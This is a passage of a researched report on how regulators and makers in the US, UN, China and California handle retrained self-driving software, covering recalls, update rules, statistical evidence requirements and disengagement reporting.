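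The same arguments came up in the US Congress in 2026. In February, a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would override state laws on automated vehicles (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). The bill would also require makers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators (the law firm Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*). The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) criticised the bill for letting makers certify themselves against subjective terms such as "sufficient". In testimony on an earlier draft, Brooks (2026) objected that makers could put cars into commercial service without telling the public or undergoing even a minimal federal safety evaluation.

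Koopman believes that good intentions cannot replace independent oversight. He told Congress that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety (Koopman, 2023), and in May 2025 he published a proposal to make UL 4600 "objective and repeatable for regulatory use". So the standard's main author agrees with part of the criticism, at least where regulators want to rely on the standard.

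A bill for trucks would go further than UL 4600 by setting a minimum level of safety. UL Standards & Engagement explains that the BUILD America 250 Act would require a maker's safety case to show that an automated truck is at least as safe as one without an automated driving system. Makers could use UL 4600 to organise their safety cases, as the trucking company Gatik already does. They would also need a fair comparison with human drivers, which Koopman and Widen consider difficult to establish.

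## 2021 to 2026: Regulators handle learning as software updates

When a carmaker retrains a driving model and sends it to its cars, most regulators treat the new model as a software update. The rules on updates therefore determine whether anyone outside the company examines it before it drives on public roads.

### From a braking event to a new version

The hypothetical motorway car gets a new model every six weeks. A cycle of fleet learning could go like this:

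1. The car saves a recording when something triggers it, such as hard braking, a disagreement between two sensors, or a driver pressing the accelerator to cancel the braking.
2. It uploads the recording, often only a short clip, because a fleet produces far too much data to send in full.
3. People or other software label the clip, for example as a bridge's shadow with no obstacle.
4. Engineers add the labelled clips to the training data and retrain the network.
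5. They run regression tests to check that the new version still handles what the old one handled well.
6. Some cars run the new model in the background while the old one drives, and engineers compare the two. Many developers call this shadow mode.
7. The maker releases the new version to a small share of the fleet, then to more cars if the records look normal.
8. If they do not, it rolls the cars back to the old version.

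Regression tests cover only the situations in the test catalogue. Nouri and colleagues reported in 2022 that the industry still found retrained features very hard to test. Engineers struggled to reproduce the scenarios behind a failure and to measure how much a simulation differs from the production car.

Running version 13 in the background tests it in real traffic while version 12 still controls the car. The trial can show that version 13 would have braked half a second later for a slowing lorry, but not what would have happened next. Drivers don't receive version 13's warnings either, so the trial provides no evidence about takeovers. Unless the maker tests those warnings on drivers separately, customers in the first stage of the release will be the first to respond to them.

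Nouri and colleagues trace staged release to companies such as Google and Spotify, which try new features on a small group of users. Unlike a faulty playlist, which affects only the person using it, a faulty driving model also affects people in other cars, who have not agreed to take part.

### Why interventions are a biased sample

Interventions are convenient training examples but imperfect ones, because people notice some errors much more readily than others.

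Suppose version 12 brakes needlessly 1,000 times in a month and brakes too late 50 times. Drivers cancel the needless braking 900 times, but they step in only 10 times when the car brakes late. Needless braking is 20 times as common as late braking, but it appears 90 times as often in the recorded interventions. A network trained on these recordings learns mainly to brake less, which is one way version 13 could brake too late for the dark lorry under the bridge.

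Crash records contain examples of missing and accidental interventions. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sorts 467 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot into three categories. In 211, the car hit something although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In another 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road. A training set built from driver interventions would lack a correction for many of the 211 crashes and include an accidental intervention for the 111. Data from a Level 3 fleet would probably lack more corrections, because its drivers, unlike Autopilot's, don't have to watch the road while the system is driving.

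Once a driver brakes, even with good reason, nobody finds out whether the car would have handled the situation alone. In a driverless taxi, a remote assistant often steps in after the car signals for help, so records of these interventions overrepresent problems that the car detected.

Engineers can reduce the bias by also uploading random stretches of driving and having people check them for errors that no driver corrected. This review is inefficient because most clips show uneventful driving. Engineers can also give rare errors more weight in training, and use simulation to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

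### What UN Regulation 156 requires

UN Regulation 156 took effect in January 2021. It covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that allow software updates, and it sets requirements for both the manufacturer's organisation and the vehicle.

The maker needs a certificate for its software update management system, the processes it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that this differs from conventional vehicle regulation because it relies on audits. Assessors examine the management system and interview the people involved.

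For every update, the maker must record the update's purpose, which systems it may affect, whether the maker sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. The maker must also be able to tell the user about changes to the vehicle's functions before the update is installed.

The regulation also introduces a software identification number, the RXSWIN, where X is the number of another UN regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* gives the example of RX79SWIN for steering equipment, covered by Regulation 79. The number represents all the software relevant to approval under that other regulation. The maker only has to change it when an update leads to a new or extended approval, so two different driving models can carry the same number. An auditable register must list the exact software versions behind each number, with data such as hash values. A hash is a short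 code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

To find out whether an update affects an approval, the maker must assess three things:

- whether the update changes any parameter that defines an approved system or that the authority used to approve it;
- whether it adds, alters or enables functions compared with the approved vehicle, including whether old test results "no longer cover the vehicle";
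- whether it affects any other system needed for safe operation, or changes what the vehicle could do when its owner registered it.

The maker judges whether an update affects the approval, and the authority mainly checks that the maker has a sound process for doing so. If the approval is affected, the maker has to ask for an extension or a new approval. Otherwise it can release the update and keep the record for an audit.

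According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the requirement has applied in the EU since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers change approved characteristics through updates after registration. Since July 2026 it has applied to all new complete vehicles from those makers.

### Version 13 under the regulation

Version 13 of the motorway car has the same sensors, top speed and ODD as version 12, so it probably passes the first assessment. The second assessment is harder. The car still brakes for obstacles, but the authority approved it based on tests of an older network. The regulation has no measure of how much a network can change before those results stop applying.

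On a strict reading, retraining always invalidates the results, as Ullrich and colleagues argued it does earlier proofs, so the maker would need almost nine extensions a year. On a lenient reading, the results hold as long as version 13 passes the same tests. That version could pass a test with an ordinary stationary car in daylight and still brake too late for the lorry.

The assessment does not mention human takeover. If version 13 gives drivers five seconds instead of eight to respond to a failing camera, a careful maker would record this as an altered function, but the regulation does not require a new test with drivers. The notice to users would probably describe better handling of shadows, but it could not warn them about the lorry, which the maker does not know about.

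The rule on restoring old software also covers only "a failed or interrupted update", after which the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or to a safe state. A model that installs correctly and then drives worse has not failed in this sense, so the maker has to plan that rollback itself.

The UN regulation fits in-vehicle learning poorly. It defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, but a network that adjusts its own weights receives no package. The maker must also be able to verify that the software in the car matches the register. If the hash used for this check covers the weights, the check would fail after the first adjustment.

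UN working groups are still revising the system. GlobalAutoRegs, which indexes their papers, lists a French proposal from April 2026. The proposal would let manufacturers apply for approvals that distinguish software for cars already on the road from software for new cars. It would also let them extend an approval for registered cars after production has ended. Both changes would suit fleet learning, in which a ten-year-old car may still receive newly trained models.

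Germany has reported a case in which one authority certified the update system and another approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. It wants a single authority to do both. A British paper warned that this would have "huge consequences" for makers that use several authorities. The German concern is substantial for retrained models, because the authority that approved the driving system may not be the one that audited how the maker decides whether an update affects that system.

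### Recalls after release in the United States

An American carmaker can release a new driving model without asking the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). If the carmaker or NHTSA later identifies a safety defect, the carmaker files a recall report and provides a free remedy. The remedy can be another software update, so recalled cars may never visit a workshop. If NHTSA doubts that the remedy worked, it can open a further investigation called a recall query.

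Some safety-related updates do not become recalls. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into Tesla's remote driving feature after the company released several updates that improved obstacle detection and the handling of blocked cameras. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that the agency considered the incidents too rare and too minor for further action. A maker files no recall report for an ordinary update, so outsiders may learn little about what it found or how it tested the change.

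### Tesla's recall of two million cars

In December 2023, after several conversations with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars to change how Autopilot monitors and warns the driver. The recall followed an NHTSA investigation, escalated in June 2022, that covered 956 reported crashes. Foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged confidence in drivers but did too little to keep them attentive.

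NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out the five changes:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers confuse which functions are on | An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the lever. With it on, an accidental steering override also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
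| Drivers stop paying attention right after switching it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers disengage from driving | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on the cabin camera |
| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The first change is to the override. Without this change, a driver could cancel the automated steering by nudging the wheel, but cruise control would keep the car at speed and the driver might not realise that nobody was steering.

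NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, had received the software update by the end of 2025. But installation does not show that the update works, and NHTSA had doubts within months of the recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records that the agency closed its original investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query the same day.

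By then NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed. In nine the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip, and five followed an accidental steering override. When its test centre covered the cabin camera, it found no difference in when the warnings began between the old and new software. Existing owners had to find the one-pull setting in a menu and could switch it on or off while driving.

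Even an effective remedy would leave some crashes, so the 20 crashes do not establish that this one failed. The agency needed crash rates to judge it, so it asked Tesla for the weekly distance driven with and without the new software. The covered-camera result is stronger evidence of failure, at least for drivers the camera cannot see. Koopman said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

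The inquiry also exposed two problems specific to recalls by software update. Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of the new monitoring that follows activation, which showed that a later update can alter a remedy the regulator is still evaluating. Tesla had also released updates to address skidding on wet roads and collisions in turn lanes without including them in the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why.

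Almost five months after Tesla filed the recall, NHTSA asked in its letter whether the company had tested the one-pull setting with human participants and what reduction in crashes it had predicted. These are good questions for any update that changes how people take control.

### Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns its fleet, so it does not depend on customers to install an update. Three of its recalls were at different stages of repair when the company reported them:

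| Recall | What the cars did | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moved off again while a school bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out | All affected cars already had the new software |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not always stop for a possibly impassable flooded lane on faster roads | All affected cars had an interim remedy |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No final fix, so Waymo kept the cars off freeways |

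The first two rows come from reports Waymo filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The third comes from Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026), which counts 11 entries into closed lanes.

An update probably introduced the school bus fault. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the fault affected software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. If those dates are right, robotaxis drove with the fault for about 11 weeks. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after media reports. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo had updated the cars by 17 November and believed they now handled school buses better than human drivers.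 Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after it had completed the repair.

But the incidents continued after Waymo said it had updated the software. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more in November and asked the company to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The NTSB is investigating another from 12 January 2026, along with similar cases in Austin. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed the fix.

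That suggests the fix was incomplete, or that a second fault produces the same behaviour. It does not mean the update made things worse, because the period after it was about four times as long as the 11 weeks before it, and schools and journalists were by then looking for violations. Evidence that a new version solved the problem may take a year to collect, even though a fleet can receive it within days.

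### China requires makers to file updates first

China's government has a larger role before an update is released. In 2021, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology barred vehicle makers from adding or updating automated driving functions online without approval. In February 2025, the ministry and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued a notice on market access, recalls and online updates for connected vehicles. The notice requires makers to file an update with the ministry before releasing it and prohibits them from using updates to conceal defects.

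China's mandatory standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 156, it requires the maker to have an update management system. Read plainly, the 2021 rule would require approval for version 13 of the motorway car because it updates an automated driving function, even though its specification has not changed.

China also wants international rules on the data that cars collect. In May 2026 it supported a new UN group on vehicle data security and offered to propose a framework by February 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such rules could limit what data a carmaker uploads from one country to train a model for another.

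### The engineering work between versions

Regulatory approval is only one source of delay. Nouri and colleagues found in a 2022 interview study that most difficulties arose inside the company. They grouped these into nine challenges, several of which would remain even if regulators approved updates instantly.

Hardware limits what a software update can safely change. Suppose a maker wants to raise a car's top motorway speed from 110 to 130 kilometres per hour. At a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the braking distance grows from 117 to 163 metres. If the cameras cannot detect obstacles that far ahead, retraining the software cannot make the change safe. A new cyber-security mechanism may also violate a functional safety requirement, so a change in either area means rechecking the other.

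Companies often wrote the safety argument as ordinary text and kept the evidence in several tools, which made it slow to find and update everything a new version affected. Practitioners also had to follow national rules that may forbid some changes to an approved vehicle. Nouri and colleagues concluded that companies should automate more of this work, since nearly every step required a person to think through the change.

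Newer research has begun to do that. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case template for systems in which one network does the driving from sensor input onwards. Six of the seven authors work at the University of Warwick and one at Wayve, a British company that develops such systems. The template divides the safety case into requirements, testing and the period after deployment. For each part, engineers consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment, and fill in spreadsheets that software can turn into diagrams of the argument.

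The template also includes space for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false. For version 13, an engineer could write, "The network may have reduced false braking by becoming slower to react to dark objects." The team would then have to refute this or openly accept it as a remaining risk. That could prompt a test with a dark lorry, but only if someone thinks of the objection. Chen and colleagues also criticise an established method for assuring machine learning because it focuses on development and does not fully address systems that learn while running.

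### Slow fixes and untested changes

Supporters of fast release argue that each week of review leaves a known fault in cars on the road, while those who favor prior approval answer that a new version may contain a worse fault that nobody knows about. Which concern matters more depends on the update.

Suppose a fault in the motorway fleet causes one injury crash every 40 days and the maker has a fix ready. If approval takes 60 days, the delay leads to 1.5 crashes on average. But the new version may have a worse fault, which causes a crash every four days and takes 30 days to find. If the chance of this is one in ten, immediate release leads to 0.75 crashes on average, fewer than waiting would, even if the review would have caught every such fault. If the chance is above one in five, waiting is safer.

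If the new version only makes the ride smoother, waiting does not reduce safety, while immediate release still causes 0.75 crashes. The case for speed therefore applies only to safety fixes. Makers weaken that case when they combine an urgent fix with other changes to save on impact analyses, because the fix then comes with the risks of those changes.

The American system does not always produce quick fixes either. Tesla issued its recall eighteen months after regulators escalated the Autopilot investigation, although it needed no one's permission to change the warnings. Waymo repaired its cars before it filed the school bus recall, but the violations continued after the repair.

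A maker can often restrict the system immediately and take longer to prepare the new model. Waymo did this by keeping its cars off freeways, and BMW's team can switch off its Level 3 system on individual stretches of road. A restriction removes most of the risk of waiting, although people then make those trips some other way, perhaps less safely. A restriction would suit the motorway car well because the driver can always drive instead.

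Prior approval also helps only if the authority tests for the right thing. A track test with a parked school bus might have caught Waymo's fault in August 2025, but only if the test ran long enough for the car to start moving again.

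## 2016 to 2026: How much road evidence survives a model change

The maker of the motorway car can count version 12's safe miles as evidence for version 13 only if the two versions behave alike in the situations that lead to crashes. Just after retraining, nobody knows whether they do.

The problem is worst for deaths, because fatal crashes are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to collect evidence about them.

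### How far a car must drive without a death

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of a fatal crash in every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F) to the power of n. If that chance is only 5%, a car this dangerous would rarely get so far, so a tester can reject the rate F with 95% confidence. Setting the chance equal to 1 − confidence and solving for n gives, for small F:

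miles = −ln(1 − confidence) ÷ failure rate

The validation distance in ISO 21448 comes from the same formula, with α in place of 1 − confidence.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing −ln(0.05), which is about 3, by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

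That is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that makers cannot use deaths in test driving to establish safety before release. Injuries require much less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

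The 95% means that a car exactly as deadly as the average human driver would have a 5% chance of passing the test, not that the car is 95% likely to be safe.

### Restarting the count every six weeks

The motorway fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 500 kilometres a day, would take about 2.4 years to cover 275 million miles. With a new version every six weeks, the maker would release 21 more in that time. If the mileage count restarts with each version, none would exceed about 13 million miles. A version as deadly as the average human driver would have an 87% chance of completing its six weeks without a death.

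A strict restart therefore makes the test impossible to complete unless the fleet grows to 21 times its size. But if the test never restarts, a long record from good versions can hide a bad one.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. It compared its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same places. Its cars had about 180 crashes with any injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

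The mileage is ample for these outcomes overall, but less so within a single city. For example, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so cars that crashed as often as human drivers would still have had a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths alone and does not report them separately. Its total of 271 million miles is close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure is for one unchanged system with no deaths. Their figure also uses a national death rate that includes freeways, whereas Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo's total therefore provides no evidence about how its cars handle closed freeway lanes, the subject of the November 2026 recall.

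Waymo pools all its software and hardware releases in one set of results. There must be many, since the school bus recall alone involved separate releases in August and November 2025. The company says dividing the miles would leave too few in each group, and notes that studies of emergency braking often pool several manufacturers' systems. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the average effect of Waymo's cars on road safety, but it makes a change in the latest version hard to see. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 24 million of the 271 million miles, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%.

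Those 24 million miles are what the fleet covers in six weeks, since Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. The table shows how many events to expect over that distance:

| Outcome | At the human rate | At Waymo's average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 90 | 16 |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 39 | 7 |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 5 | 0.3 |
| Death (national average, all roads) | 0.3 | Not reported |

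Six weeks are therefore enough to show that a single version has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but it is harder to show that it is as safe as the version before. If the new version had twice the injury crash rate, it would have about 32 such crashes instead of 16, and the increase would be easy to detect. An increase of a quarter, to 20, would be hard to distinguish from chance, because an unchanged version would have at least 20 about one time in five. Changes in serious injuries are even harder to detect. A version with five times its predecessors' rate of serious-injury crashes would still have about a one in four chance of having none in six weeks. Safety performance indicators such as hard braking give results sooner, but the maker has to assume that they rise and fall with serious crashes.

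Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it releases a safety-relevant update. Waymo uses the crash record as a later check on that process, not to decide whether a new version is ready. The 271 million miles are therefore indirect evidence about the next version, based on the reasoning that a process that has produced safe versions will probably produce another. The record supports this reasoning, but the same process also failed to catch the school bus fault.

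### Disputes over the comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall 68% figure is based on 64 crashes, and the researchers had to judge from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

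Under-reporting by human drivers affects Waymo's figures too. About a third of human injury crashes never reach police records, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national estimate, and the share of unreported crashes may differ in Waymo's cities, but an error in it could not plausibly account for the whole reduction.

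Other criticisms concern how widely the result applies. Analysts objected that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that insurers want claims data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before they price automated miles differently. The human benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers. Waymo has compared its system with an attentive, sober driver in other research, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for them.

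The most serious gap for judging updates is in the federal data. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for any other company, let alone for one version of its software. The IIHS president, David Harkey, said the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

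### The belief that a new version is no worse

A maker can use Bayesian statistics to give the old miles partial credit instead of discarding them or counting them in full. An assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. The usual method requires a probability for every possible rate, which nobody can justify for a retrained network. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. The assessor then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result.

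Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied this to a new system that engineers believe to be better than the old one, such as a replacement for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The central belief is that the new system is no worse than the existing one:

probability(new failure rate ≤ old failure rate) = c

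Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the new system is exactly as good as the old one and a 10% chance that it fails every time. Its expected failure probability is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.101, which is about 100 times that of the old system. The figure is this high because being 90% sure that the new system is no worse puts no limit on how bad it could be if it is worse.

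A few tests remove most of this pessimism. In a similar case, where the assessor also has a 1% doubt about the old system, the worst-case expectation starts at 0.111. It falls to about 0.005 after ten tests without a failure and to 0.00104 after 1,000. It never falls below 0.001, because the assessor has stated no reason to believe that either system is better than that.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one, a shortcut that looks cautious when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their cases, the old system's expected failure probability is about 0.001. After 10,000 tests of the new system without a failure, the shortcut puts the new system's expected failure probability at 0.00008, while the true worst case is 0.00014. The shortcut lets successful tests count as evidence that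 the new system is much better than the old one, although the assessor knew only that it was no worse.

### What one per cent of doubt costs

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to automated cars. It considers an assessor who is 90% sure, before any road driving, that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The first version then needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to support a claim with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is only 10% sure, it needs 476 million. Prior confidence can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed, but only if the maker can justify it.

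Suppose the first version has driven its 69 million miles and the maker replaces it. How far the new version must drive without a death to support the same claim depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the first. The rows for 95% and 90% use Zhao and colleagues' formula, and the last column assumes a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

| Belief that the new version is no worse | New miles without a death | Time needed |
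|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 95% | About 73 million | 18 weeks |
| 90% | About 117 million | 29 weeks |
| 80% | About 170 million | 43 weeks |

Even if the assessor is 95% sure, the new version needs slightly more miles than the old one did. With a new model every six weeks, this fleet could drive enough miles to support the claim only if the assessor were almost 99% sure each time.

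Even with 80% confidence that the second version is an improvement, it needs more driving than the first version did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the first version benefited from a strong belief that it had met its safety target, while the second has only the weaker belief that it is no worse than the first. A very long record for the old version can even increase the distance the new one needs, because it makes it more likely that the old version was close to perfect. A new version could then be worse than the old one and still have seemed a good replacement.

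A maker would find it very hard to justify, from its own history, a 99% belief that a new release is no worse than the last. By the zero-failure formula, it would need about 300 comparable releases, none worse than the one before. At almost nine releases a year, that would take more than 30 years. The maker would also have to know whether each release had been worse, and it cannot measure this for deaths. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on the belief, although medical regulators and French railway law use informal versions of it.

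A car's engineering can justify more confidence in an update than its road history alone. If a separate, conventional safety system can stop the car when the network fails, and the update leaves that system unchanged, the total risk may change little. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, retraining also changes which failures the safety system has to catch. An emergency brake that made up for the errors of version 12 may not handle the different errors of version 13.

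### Changing the season instead of the software

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao applied the method to an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their example, difficult scenarios such as rain in the dark make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. On that basis, they are 90% sure that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving.

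They then ask how confident an assessor can be that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. With 200 successful summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident. Adding 1,000 successful winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. In this example, an old winter scenario therefore adds about an eighth as much confidence as a new summer one. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the car does no worse in summer than in winter.

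A change of season is a more favourable case than retraining, because engineers can look up how often it rains but have no similar statistic for how retraining has changed a network's errors. Even for the seasons, no formula turns 14% and 9% into a belief of 90%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

Beliefs about context can also be wrong. Littlewood and colleagues cite the navigation platform of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5 because they mistakenly believed the new rocket would be no more demanding.

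### Tests that a new version can repeat

Regression tests don't require anyone to judge how much the old evidence is worth, because each rerun of a recorded scenario produces new evidence about version 13.

Simulation makes this efficient for rare events. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles. If version 13 passes 3,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that it crashes in at most one in 1,000 cut-ins. That is at most one such crash per 10 million miles, which would take about 30 million miles to show on the road. Waymo used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its system in the place of each driver involved. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

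These figures hold only if the simulated events resemble real ones, including in how other people react to the car. Like regression tests, simulations cover only the situations engineers chose.

Staged release can limit the harm from problems that nobody thought to test for. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal called "confidence bootstrapping", which links the size of each stage to a conservative prediction for the next one. Suppose the maker is 90% sure that version 13 has no new fault that could cause a serious crash, but doesn't know how often such a fault would cause one. At the start, it can promise only a 90% chance of avoiding such a crash. After a million miles without one, the chance of avoiding one is at least 97% over the next million miles and at least 99.6% over the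 next 100,000, whatever the fault's rate.

Staging a release exposes fewer people while the uncertainty is greatest, but it does not reduce the total distance needed to prove a very low death rate. Staging also takes time, and a six-week cycle leaves little time between the first stage and the next version.

### What the records must contain

All these methods depend on what the car records. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre the driving model proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can err by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre, but a coarse log shows only that an error occurred. The researchers extended conservative Bayesian inference to such logs and found that the resulting safety claims can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to interpret the missing details cautiously.

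The kind of error matters as well as the number. Suppose versions 12 and 13 in the motorway car each make four errors in 50,000 decisions, but version 12's are all needless braking and version 13's are all missed obstacles. The two versions would look equally reliable in a log that only counted errors.

Salako and Muhammad want the record of each decision to include the software version, the sensor data behind the decision and the driving conditions. They group decisions into narrow slices, such as dry urban junctions by day at 10 to 15 metres per second with software version 5.2. A new software version starts a new slice even if the road and weather are the same.

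Someone also has to judge whether each of the monitor's decisions was right. If the monitor allowed a manoeuvre, the following seconds usually show whether it was safe. If the monitor intervened, engineers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, as they do when a driver intervenes. The study's calculations assume that these judgements are correct, and its sample log is synthetic, so the study does not show how large the error would be for a real fleet.

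## 2014 to 2026: California counts human takeovers, then changes the count

For more than a decade, California required companies that tested automated cars to report each year how often a person had needed to take over. These disengagement reports became the best-known public record of human intervention in automated driving. Companies did not have to include the software version, so the reports could not show whether people stepped in more or less often after a company retrained its model. In April 2026, the state replaced the reports with a different count, which also does not require the software version.

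### What companies had to report

The last version of the old rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a switch out of automated mode because the company or the car had detected a failure of the technology, or because safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". In a driverless car, the second reason applied when the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required someone to deactivate the technology. If a test driver took over to park the car at the end of a shift, that did not count as a disengagement.

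Each report covered the year to 30 November. For every disengagement, the company gave the type of road, whether the car had a driver, and an explanation a non-technical person could understand. It also stated whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement. The company also gave the monthly distance each car had driven in automated mode.

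### What researchers learned from the reports

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, found that test drivers took control in 0.83 seconds on average. Drivers who had covered more automated miles reacted more slowly, which the researchers took as a sign of growing trust. That fits the complacency investigators later found in the Tempe test driver.

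*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed reports from 2014 to 2017, when 144 cars drove 1,116,605 automated miles and had 5,328 disengagements, or about one every 210 miles. The paper attributed 64% of the disengagements mainly to the machine learning systems that perceive the road and decide how to drive. The percentage is approximate because it is based on the companies' short descriptions, but it suggests that broken hardware was not the usual reason for a person to step in.

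Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) covered the same years in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, describing the data as fragmented and pointing out several shortcomings in the regulations. The reporting system nevertheless continued for years. The last annual figures, published in February 2026, covered more than nine million test miles.

### Why nobody could compare the rates

Ranking the companies by miles per disengagement revealed little about which car was safest, because each company decided for itself whether safety had required a takeover. If a test driver braked because a cyclist wobbled, one company might report the event, while another might leave it out after concluding that its car would have handled the situation safely.

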